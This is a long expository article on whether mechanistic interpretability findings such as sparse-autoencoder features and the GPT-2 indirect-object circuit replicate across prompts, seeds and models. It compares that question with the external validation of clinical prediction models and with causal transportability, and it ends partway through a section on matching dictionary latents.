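# Do mechanistic interpretability findings transfer across datasets, seeds and sites?

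## What does a mechanistic finding claim, and what can change when it is tested again?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that explains a neural network's output by examining the computations inside it. Researchers identify parts of a network, such as a direction in its internal numbers or a small group of components called a circuit, and say what each part does. A typical finding is that 26 specific components of a language model determine which person in a sentence received the drink. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how networks develop during training, notes that most circuit studies cover a single model, often at a single saved point in its training. Whether a finding holds when something changes depends first on what the researchers claimed.

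### Inside a language model

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-2 small reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Training adjusts numbers called weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The model uses these weights to compute other numbers, called activations, which vary with the input. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, a block of simple units called neurons.

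The model keeps a running sum for every token, called the residual stream. It starts as a list of numbers that encodes the token, and each layer reads from it and adds its own result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because the layers exchange information only through this sum. Attention heads move information between tokens by reading from the residual stream at one token and writing to the stream at another. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

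Rotating the coordinates of a model's residual stream and adjusting the weights to match doesn't change the model's behavior. The 300th number in one model's residual stream therefore has no natural counterpart in another's, even if both were trained on the same text.

### Features and dictionaries

A feature is a direction in a network's activations that researchers interpret as representing one property of the input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write an activation that contains several features as $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is its strength.

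Many neurons do not stand for a single property. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The features then interfere with each other, but the interference stays low as long as few of them are present at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in a toy network with five features and two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were common, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

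The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. The toy-model paper tentatively defines a feature as a property to which a large enough network will reliably dedicate a neuron. A property found in only one network would hardly qualify, so this definition already includes an expectation of transfer. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also cites recent work in which some interpretable features have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

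To find feature directions, researchers train a second, small network on the activations of the first. This is a sparse autoencoder, or dictionary. Let $z$ be the activation at one layer and one token, a list of $d$ numbers. In the standard form that Shu and colleagues set out, an encoder turns $z$ into a longer list $h(z)$, and a decoder rebuilds $z$ from it:

$$h(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z\,W_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

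$$\hat{z} = h(z)\,W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are tables of learned weights, $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $h(z)$ has $m$ entries, with $m$ much larger than $d$, and $\hat{z}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert h(z) \rVert_1$$

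The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of all entries of $h(z)$ and so penalises using many of them. A higher $\alpha$ gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction. Newer designs replace the penalty with a rule for which entries stay active. TopK dictionaries keep the K largest entries and set the others to zero, and JumpReLU dictionaries drop every entry below a learned threshold. The JumpReLU dictionary in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) has a target average of 50 active entries per token.

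Each of the $m$ entries is a latent. Its column in $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the encoder direction, which detects a pattern in the activation, and its row in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder direction, which writes that pattern into the reconstruction. The loss does not measure meaning. The claim is the label that a researcher gives a latent after looking at the texts that activate it.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe a latent that activates mostly on apostrophes. Deleting it lowered the logit of "s" more than that of any other token, which makes sense for words like "let's". It did not activate on every apostrophe, and two other latents covered contexts such as "I'll" and "don't". The dictionary can't show whether the model has one apostrophe feature or three, and a dictionary trained from different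 random initial weights might divide these contexts differently.

### Circuits, patching and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a given task. The best-studied example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds all the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. They attributed this procedure to 26 attention heads. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has appeared before, S-Inhibition Heads steer attention away from "John", and Name Mover Heads copy "Mary" to the output. Other heads support these or work against them.

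The main tool for finding such parts is activation patching, which swaps an internal value between two runs and measures the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out the procedure. Take the sentence above as the clean prompt and, as the corrupted prompt, the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations. Then run it on the clean prompt, but overwrite the output of one head with the saved value. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, express the result as a score, given here without its averaging signs:

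$$S(e, x, x_{\mathrm{corr}}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\mathrm{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

Here $e$ is the component under test, $x$ is the clean prompt and $x_{\mathrm{corr}}$ is the corrupted one. $M_e$ is the value the component takes on a given prompt. $Y$ is the output measure, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this logit difference partly because it also reveals components that work against the right answer. A strongly negative score means the head carried information favouring "Mary".

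Patching a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while patching a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the two tests can give different answers. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads did the copying instead. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result concerns only the difference between the two prompts, and does not support claims about behaviour on other kinds of prompt.

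Faithfulness is how well a circuit on its own reproduces the behaviour of the full model. To measure it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves grammar but removes the information about who is who. They then compared logit differences:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}}$$

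The circuit favoured the right name 87% as strongly as the full model, which scored 3.56. A score above 100% is no better than one equally far below it, because the circuit then favours the right name more than the model does. The score depends on how one switches off the rest of the network. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) switched off connections instead of whole heads, and the median score for the same circuit rose well above 100%.

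### What can vary

A full statement of a finding therefore includes the model, the prompts and the method, as well as the parts of the model involved and what they do. Any of these can change in a retest. The table lists these changes from smallest to largest, by how much of the original set-up they replace.

| What changes | What normally stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary seed | Model, data, settings | A second dictionary learns from the same activations but starts from other random weights |
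| Prompts | Model, method | The sentence gains the words "Mary was happy" |
| Dictionary training data | Model | The dictionary learns from medical notes instead of web text |
| Analysis settings | Model, prompts | Researchers set a head's output to zero instead of to its average |
| Model seed | Architecture, training text | The developers retrain the model from other random weights, sometimes with the text in another order |
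| Architecture or size | The task, sometimes the training text | GPT-2 medium takes the place of GPT-2 small |
| Team or hospital | Only what the original report specifies | Another laboratory writes its own code, or another hospital has other patients and scanners |

The order does not measure the size of the effect. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares how large a circuit two versions of a model need for the indirect object task, one with standard and one with adversarial training, in a graph of 32,491 connections. The two versions tie at a faithfulness target of 85%, but the standard model needs a much larger circuit closer to full faithfulness. Which model looks simpler therefore depends on the threshold the analyst picked. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) similarly reports that setting the wrong number of active latents in a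 dictionary leads to wrong features.

A change of team or hospital usually brings several of the other changes, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a failure. Such a change also exposes gaps in reporting. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to reproduce, on openly available models, a finding about how a language model plans its rhymes. The original report omitted the strength of its interventions and the baseline probabilities, so the replication had to reconstruct them.

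### Unchanged application and repeated discovery

A researcher can test a finding in a new setting by applying it exactly as first stated, without refitting anything, and checking whether it still works. This is unchanged application. Its clinical counterpart is external validation, which tests a finished prediction model on data from elsewhere. In repeated discovery, the researcher instead runs the discovery method again in the new setting and compares the result with the original. *Certified Circuits* (2026) makes a similar distinction between tests of a fixed circuit on altered inputs and cases where the discovered circuit itself changes with the dataset.

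The answers can differ widely, as they do for the indirect object circuit. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added a sentence so that "Mary" also occurred twice, and then another so that it occurred three times. The three-step procedure should fail on these prompts, because it discards every repeated name and no name is left. The full model's logit difference, which measures how strongly it favors the correct name, fell from 3.484 to 2.118 and then to 1.227. The original circuit, applied unchanged, still had logit differences of 2.722 and 3.174 on the two altered prompts. Its faithfulness, ideally 1, rose from 0.895 to 1.285 and then to 2.586.

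The test itself caused this result. In the original sentences only "John" repeats, so the circuit includes only the path from the second "John" to the heads that detect duplicates. The test switches off everything else, so those heads get no information about the second "Mary", and the circuit still suppresses "John" as it did in the original sentences.

When Nainani and colleagues searched for a circuit on the new sentences, they found all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original circuit, plus 10 extra connections for the doubled name and 20 for the tripled one. Repeating the search had largely succeeded, even though applying the original circuit unchanged had failed. This success is somewhat weakened because part of the search started from the old circuit, and the new circuits recovered only about 77% of the model's logit difference.

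Conversely, two circuits can reproduce a model about equally well but share so few connections that anyone comparing them would say the finding had not replicated. Méloux and colleagues searched for a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on a task that asks for a year later than a given one. Under one choice of settings, the circuit had 28 connections and disagreed with the full model on 19% of inputs. Under another, it had 10 connections and disagreed on 20%. The overlap they report implies that the circuits shared only three of the 35 connections found in total.

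A replication can reproduce an effect without confirming the explanation for it. *Planning or Improvisation?* reproduced the shape of the original study's curve, which shows how intervening on the model changes its output, but did not find the features for the planned word that the original study described at the line break.

Both tests are possible with new prompts, but only one is possible with a retrained model, at least when the claim is about particular components. The head with the same number in the retrained model is a different head.

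### One model or models in general

Wang and colleagues made their claim about GPT-2 small, and in a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium they again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the output, though not all attended to the two names. They compared their work to the study of model organisms in biology, where one species yields lessons for others, but did not claim to have shown that GPT-2 small yields lessons for other models.

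Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows two terms from psychology for this difference. An idiographic claim describes an individual case, and a nomothetic claim describes a population. For Trott, the individual is a model with a particular architecture, starting weights and training data. The population is much less clear, since nobody has drawn a representative sample of language models. Which rows of the table matter depends on the kind of claim. An auditor who wants to know how one deployed model reaches its answers needs a finding that holds across new prompts, new dictionary seeds and reasonable changes of settings, but it need not hold after retraining. Someone who writes that "language models" solve a task in a certain way needs the finding to hold across other model seeds and architectures as well.

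Anyone making a general claim must also specify what should recur. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 9 of layer 9 to copy names in every model. Trott lists five things that might recur instead: a component's function, its position in the network, when it forms during training, its relations to other components, and the region of weight space it occupies. Trott examined heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of open models released with nine random seeds per size. In all four sizes tested, these heads tended to form after about 1,000 training steps. Their layer varied, and in the smallest model they were in the third layer for some seeds and the fourth for others. These results support the claim that such heads form early in training but contradict the claim that they sit in layer 3. Trott measured only where the heads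 attend, not what they contribute to the output.

One objection is that general claims will become unnecessary once software can find each new model's circuits automatically. Trott answers that researchers would still need a vocabulary for how models resemble one another. The objection is stronger for the auditor than this answer allows, but it depends on automatic discovery giving the same result when run twice on the same model. The two Llama circuits, which have only three connections in common, suggest that it may not.

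## How does clinical prediction research test whether a model works elsewhere?

A clinical prediction model uses facts such as age, blood pressure and test results to estimate a person's risk of having a disease now or suffering some event later. EuroSCORE, for example, estimates a heart surgery patient's risk of dying in hospital. External validation, the clinical form of unchanged application, tests such a model on data not used to develop it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that refitting the model to the new data and comparing the two equations does not count as external validation. The test needs more than one measure of accuracy, because a model can do well on one and poorly on another.

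### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well the predicted risks separate patients with the outcome from those without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), also known as the c-statistic. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

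Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the outcome. The AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged.

Two common summaries of calibration come from a regression of the observed outcomes on the model's own predictions:

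$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the predicted risk and $p$ the actual risk in the new population. The calibration slope is $b$, ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With $b = 0.5$ and $a = 0$, patients with predicted risks of 10% and 90% have actual risks of 25% and 75%. Calibration-in-the-large is the value of $a$ when the analyst fixes $b$ at 1. It should be 0, and a negative value means the predicted risks are too high on average.

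Suppose a model sorts patients into two groups and predicts a 40% risk of death for one and 10% for the other. Both figures are exactly right in hospital A, which developed the model. In hospital B, fewer patients die.

| Group | Patients | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, predicted risk 40% | 200 | 80 | 80 | 40% |
| Hospital A, predicted risk 10% | 800 | 80 | 80 | 10% |
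| Hospital B, predicted risk 40% | 250 | 100 | 50 | 20% |
| Hospital B, predicted risk 10% | 1,250 | 125 | 50 | 4% |

In both hospitals, half of the patients who died and one in seven of the survivors belong to the 40% group, so the AUC is 0.68 in both. In hospital B, the odds of death in each group are 3/8 of the predicted odds, so the calibration slope is 1, as in hospital A, but calibration-in-the-large is log(3/8), or −0.98. The model predicts 225 deaths in hospital B, and only 100 occur. If hospital B gave a risky drug to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%, it would treat all 1,500 patients, including 1,250 whose real risk is 4%.

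EuroSCORE had much the same problem. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its record in 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%.

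No single calibration figure is enough either. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Total deaths were within about 1% of the prediction, but the calibration slope was only 0.72, where 1 is ideal, because the model overstated the higher risks. A breast cancer model had a slope of 1.10, yet the observed risk of recurrence was 27% higher than predicted. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend plotting observed against predicted risk over the whole range. They add that a poorly calibrated model can still be useful. The heart attack model, for example, erred mainly at risks so high that a correction would hardly change a doctor's decision.

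### Internal and external validation

A model nearly always looks better on the patients used to build it than on other patients, because fitting also picks up chance patterns in their data. Internal validation corrects for this by estimating performance on new patients from the same population. Developers can set aside a random part of the data, or use cross-validation, in which each part is used in turn as the test set. They can also use bootstrapping, drawing many random samples from their data with replacement and rebuilding the model on each. They then measure how much better each version does on its own sample than on the full data, and subtract the average difference from the original score. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this correction lowered the AUC of a model for muscle injuries in elite footballers from 0.64 to 0.59.

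External validation tests a model on patients other than those used to develop it. In temporal validation these patients come from the same place at a different time, and in geographic validation they come from a different place. Van Calster and colleagues count both as external, but Lee, In and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, class temporal validation within one institution as internal. The definition used changes the share of models counted as externally validated. In *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a review of seven models for patients with peritonitis, that share is 14% under a strict definition and 43% under a looser one.

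Developers with data from several hospitals can also use internal-external cross-validation. They build the model on all hospitals but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. This gives a separate estimate of the model's performance at each hospital, and the spread of these estimates indicates how much performance may vary in places where the model hasn't been tested.

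Pooling the hospitals and then splitting the patients at random is a much weaker test of whether a model works elsewhere, even if the dataset covers a whole country. Every hospital then has patients in both the training and test sets, so the test measures how well the model does on more patients from the same hospitals. Anything the model learned from one hospital's particular habits or machines still helps it in the test. The glossary of *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) accordingly lists the train-test split under internal validation.

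### Pneumonia detection in three hospital systems

A model's performance can differ greatly between the sites it was trained on and new ones. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and an Indiana University network. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained the same kind of image network on NIH data, Mount Sinai data, and both together. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient had images in both the training and test data, and all the Indiana images were reserved for external testing. The table gives the AUC on test images from each source.

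| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Much of the improvement to 0.931 on the pooled test (bottom row) came from telling the hospital systems apart. Within either system, the network trained on both did about as well as the network trained on that system alone. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital system in more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly from the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Knowing that an image comes from Mount Sinai helps to rank images pooled from both systems, but it doesn't help to rank images from Indiana.

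Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by building training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two systems, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both systems had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other system, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison because only the distribution of cases between hospitals had changed.

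Indiana had only 39 positive images, so its AUCs are imprecise. The network trained on both systems also had the highest AUC there, which suggests that training on pooled data may have helped and that it was the pooled test that misled. Some of the gap in pneumonia rates reflects labelling, because Mount Sinai X-rays counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Calibration was far worse than the AUCs suggest, with a slope of 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH images and 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai images.

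Van Calster and colleagues report a similar case, in which a network that detects hip fractures had an AUC of 0.78 on a random split. The AUC fell to 0.67 when the researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, pain and other personal characteristics, and to 0.52 when they also matched on factors such as the scanner and the urgency of the order.

### Separating case mix from a changed relation

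Justice, Covinsky and Berlin distinguished two forms of generalisability in a 1999 article on prognostic information. A model is reproducible if it stays accurate for new patients from the same population, and transportable if it stays accurate in a different but related one. According to Riley and colleagues, Debray and colleagues built on this in 2015 by asking researchers to measure how closely the new patients resemble the original ones and to say which property the study tests. Researchers can measure the resemblance with a membership model, a regression that predicts from a patient's characteristics whether the patient belongs to the original or the new dataset. If the membership model does no better than chance, the datasets are alike in those characteristics, and good performance by the clinical model on the new patients is evidence only of reproducibility.

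When the populations differ, performance can fall even if the model's predicted risks are as accurate as before. Suppose the 40% and 10% predictions from the earlier example are both exactly correct at hospital C, but only 50 of its 1,000 patients are in the 40% group. The AUC drops from 0.68 to 0.57 because most patients now have the same predicted risk, so the model has little basis for distinguishing them. This drop comes from case mix, but performance can also fall because the relation between predictors and outcome changes, for example if high blood pressure raises the risk of death less in one country than in another.

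Statisticians can separate the two by calculating the AUC the model would have in the new population if every predicted risk were correct. The gap between the original AUC and this benchmark is due to case mix, and a gap between the benchmark and the observed AUC suggests that the predictions no longer fit the new population. In hospital C, the benchmark and the observed AUC are both 0.57, so case mix explains the whole drop.

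Another method is to reweight the new patients until they resemble the original ones. If the membership model gives a patient with characteristics $x$ a probability $\pi(x)$ of belonging to the original dataset, the patient gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}$$

Researchers can weight the new data so that patients of a type common in the original data count for more. Any loss in performance that disappears after weighting was due to case mix, at least as far as the recorded characteristics capture it. Van Calster and colleagues cite an external validation of 104 cardiovascular disease models in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. The new data came from clinical trials, and the patients were more alike than those in the original data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the median AUC to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from this uniformity.

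The remaining two thirds may arise because the original models fitted their own data too closely or the new hospitals measured things differently, even if the disease behaves the same way everywhere. In another study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals recorded whether patients with ovarian tumours were using hormonal therapy. About 20% of the variation in the answers came from systematic differences between clinicians, some of whom asked more thoroughly or defined the therapy differently. A model can perform worse even when measurement improves, because it learned its weights from less accurate measurements.

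### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records, released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at the University of Michigan on past records of 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The stays ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its warnings were right, according to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

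Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The two AUCs therefore reflect different definitions of sepsis as well as different sites. The difference in definitions explains some of the gap, but it doesn't excuse the model's weaker performance, because a hospital needs warnings of sepsis as its doctors define it.

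*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of this first version at other hospitals found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, so no single figure is the model's true accuracy.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, allows each hospital to adjust the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same places. The health systems still needed very different alarm thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss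 many cases or get too many alarms. All four systems had adjusted the model before using it, so the study tested four local versions and can't show whether the new design would have done as well without the adjustment.

### Recalibration and updating

Researchers call this kind of adjustment "updating", and its mildest form is recalibration. If the predictions are too high or too low throughout, the analyst adds a constant to every patient's predicted log-odds. In hospital B from the earlier example, adding −0.98 turns the predicted 40% into 20% and the 10% into 4%. If the predictions are also too extreme, the analyst multiplies the log-odds by the calibration slope as well. As long as the slope is positive, neither step changes how patients rank by predicted risk, so neither can improve the AUC.

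If the AUC is poor, the model needs more extensive changes. Researchers can re-estimate the weights of some predictors or add new ones. At the extreme, they refit everything, which amounts to developing a new model and needs far more data. Sperrin and colleagues say that each locally updated model needs its own validation, and they doubt that health services could keep track of many local versions.

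Models need continual updating because treatments and patients change. A successful model can also make its own predictions look wrong in the records, if doctors act on a high predicted risk and prevent the death. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can then observe what would have happened without the model.

### Reporting standards and actual practice

Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *From bedside to bench* that an estimated 10,000 new clinical prediction models appear every year and that few reach routine care. Two documents set the norms for judging these models. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of 27 items, divided into 52 subitems, for authors reporting the development or testing of a model. Reviewers use the questions in PROBAST+AI to judge how far to trust such a study.

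TRIPOD+AI recommends that authors describe the sources of the development and test data separately, explain why they chose them and how representative they are, and say how many hospitals the data came from and where they are. Authors should also identify any differences between the two datasets in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors, and compare the distributions of the important predictors. They should explain how they measured variation in performance between hospitals or countries. If they updated the model, they should report the changes and the updated model's performance.

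The checklist makes a bad result harder to hide by requiring authors to name every performance measure they used, report the estimates with confidence intervals, say where readers can find the study protocol (or that none exists), and discuss limitations. It has no item devoted to poor results and sets no pass mark. Authors need to report variation between hospitals only "if examined", so a study that never looked for it can still satisfy that item.

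PROBAST+AI has 34 questions, 16 on development and 18 on evaluation, and six further items on whether the study fits the reviewer's purpose, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. The questions cover four areas: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* describes what reviewers check, including where the data came from, whether they represent the intended patients, how the model was validated, and whether information leaked from the training data into the test. A high risk of bias in any one area makes the overall rating high. Because the rating concerns how the study was conducted, a careful test in which the model performs badly can still be rated at low risk of bias.

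In practice, few studies test a model elsewhere. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, reviewed 169 studies of machine learning for kidney disease, published from 2021 to 2026. Only 21 (12%) tested the model externally, 17 in another region or institution and four on an independent external dataset. None used a later period as a separate test, and only 12 assessed calibration. Using PROBAST+AI, the reviewers found a high risk of bias in the evaluation of 164 models and a low overall risk in none. They searched a single database, so a wider search might change the exact shares. Lee and colleagues found a similar rate for lung complications around surgery, where 9 of 59 publications (15%) tested a model at a truly separate institution.

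### Valid for whom?

Sperrin and colleagues propose "targeted validation", in which researchers first decide where and for whom a model should work, then test it on data that match. They criticise validating a model on whatever dataset is at hand. Their example is T-MACS, a model for detecting heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers built it with data from one Manchester hospital and tested it in others nearby. A further test in Australia and New Zealand is valuable to hospitals there but gives little evidence of how well the model would work in London. If the only available data come from elsewhere, researchers should describe the "validation gap" between those patients and the intended ones, and narrow it where possible by reweighting the data.

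Sperrin and colleagues conclude that a model meant only for the hospital that developed it may need no external validation, provided the dataset is large and the internal validation thorough. But in the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays with no errors, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A model that relies on this difference will pass an internal test at Mount Sinai and keep working there until the hospital buys new scanners. Targeted validation covers this case only if the target includes the hospital's future use of the model, and Sperrin and colleagues accept that some time always passes between validation and use.

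Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever validated once and for all. Populations and measurements differ between places and change over time, so a single external test shows only how a model performs in one setting at one time. They cite a model of death among hospital patients with covid-19, which researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the expected range in a new cohort was 0.63 to 0.87. The expected range for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital could see fewer than a quarter of the predicted deaths or nearly twice as many as predicted. Van Calster and colleagues also question journals that require "an external validation" of every new model, since researchers can then pick one favourable setting.

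Consistently good results across dozens of varied hospitals are still a sound reason to expect a good result in the next one. Van Calster and colleagues agree, but they object to calling a model "validated" without stating where, when and for whom.

### Transportability of causal effects

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim use "transportability" in another sense. Their question is whether the result of an experiment in one population can yield the effect of the same intervention in a second population, where nobody has run the experiment. In the simplest case it can, by this formula:

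$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

$P$ refers to the population of the experiment and $P^*$ to the new one. The expression $do(x)$ means that someone sets $x$, for example when a doctor gives a drug or a researcher patches an activation. The outcome is $y$, and $z$ is a characteristic such as age group. Suppose a drug cures 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones in a trial. If half the trial patients are young, the overall cure rate is 60%. In a town where 20% of patients are young, the formula gives a cure rate of 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40%, or 48%.

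The formula is correct only if patients in the same age group respond equally in both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim express such assumptions in a causal diagram that marks where the populations may differ. They also give rules for deciding from the diagram whether a valid formula exists.

A clinical model transports well if it performs about as well in a new population, which researchers check by collecting outcomes there. In Pearl and Bareinboim's sense, the drug's effect is transportable even though the cure rate falls from 60% to 48%, because researchers can calculate the new rate from the trial and the town's age distribution. Sperrin and colleagues recommend a similar method, reweighting, which combines the results for each kind of patient in proportion to their numbers in the target population. It also assumes that patients of the same kind are alike in both places. External validation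 avoids this assumption but requires outcomes from the new population. The transport formula doesn't require those outcomes, so researchers relying on it alone would not find out if older patients in the town responded less well than those in the trial.

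## How do researchers decide that two features or two circuits are the same?

When researchers repeat a discovery method, they get two dictionaries or two circuits and need a rule for deciding which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other. They have no recorded outcomes to compare against, as they would in a clinical test of a model's predictions. Different rules can give different answers for the same pair.

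### Matching latents by direction

Researchers can't match latents across dictionaries by number, because the numbering is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling a dictionary's latents doesn't change its reconstructions, as long as each encoder direction moves with its decoder direction. The decoder adds up the active latents, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. Two dictionaries trained from different seeds would therefore have even identical features in different orders, and comparing latent 5 in one with latent 5 in the other would suggest complete disagreement.

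Instead, researchers look for each latent's counterpart, usually by comparing decoder directions. Suppose dictionaries $A$ and $B$ have $m$ latents each, with decoder directions $a_i$ and $b_j$. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a_i, b_j) = \frac{a_i \cdot b_j}{\lVert a_i \rVert \, \lVert b_j \rVert}$$

It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The simplest overall score, the mean maximum cosine similarity, takes the closest direction in $B$ for each latent of $A$ and averages the results:

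$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A, B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

According to *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), a 2022 report used this score to check learned dictionaries against known features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) later used the same maxima to compare dictionaries trained with different seeds. The score's weakness is that several latents in $A$ can share a nearest neighbour in $B$.

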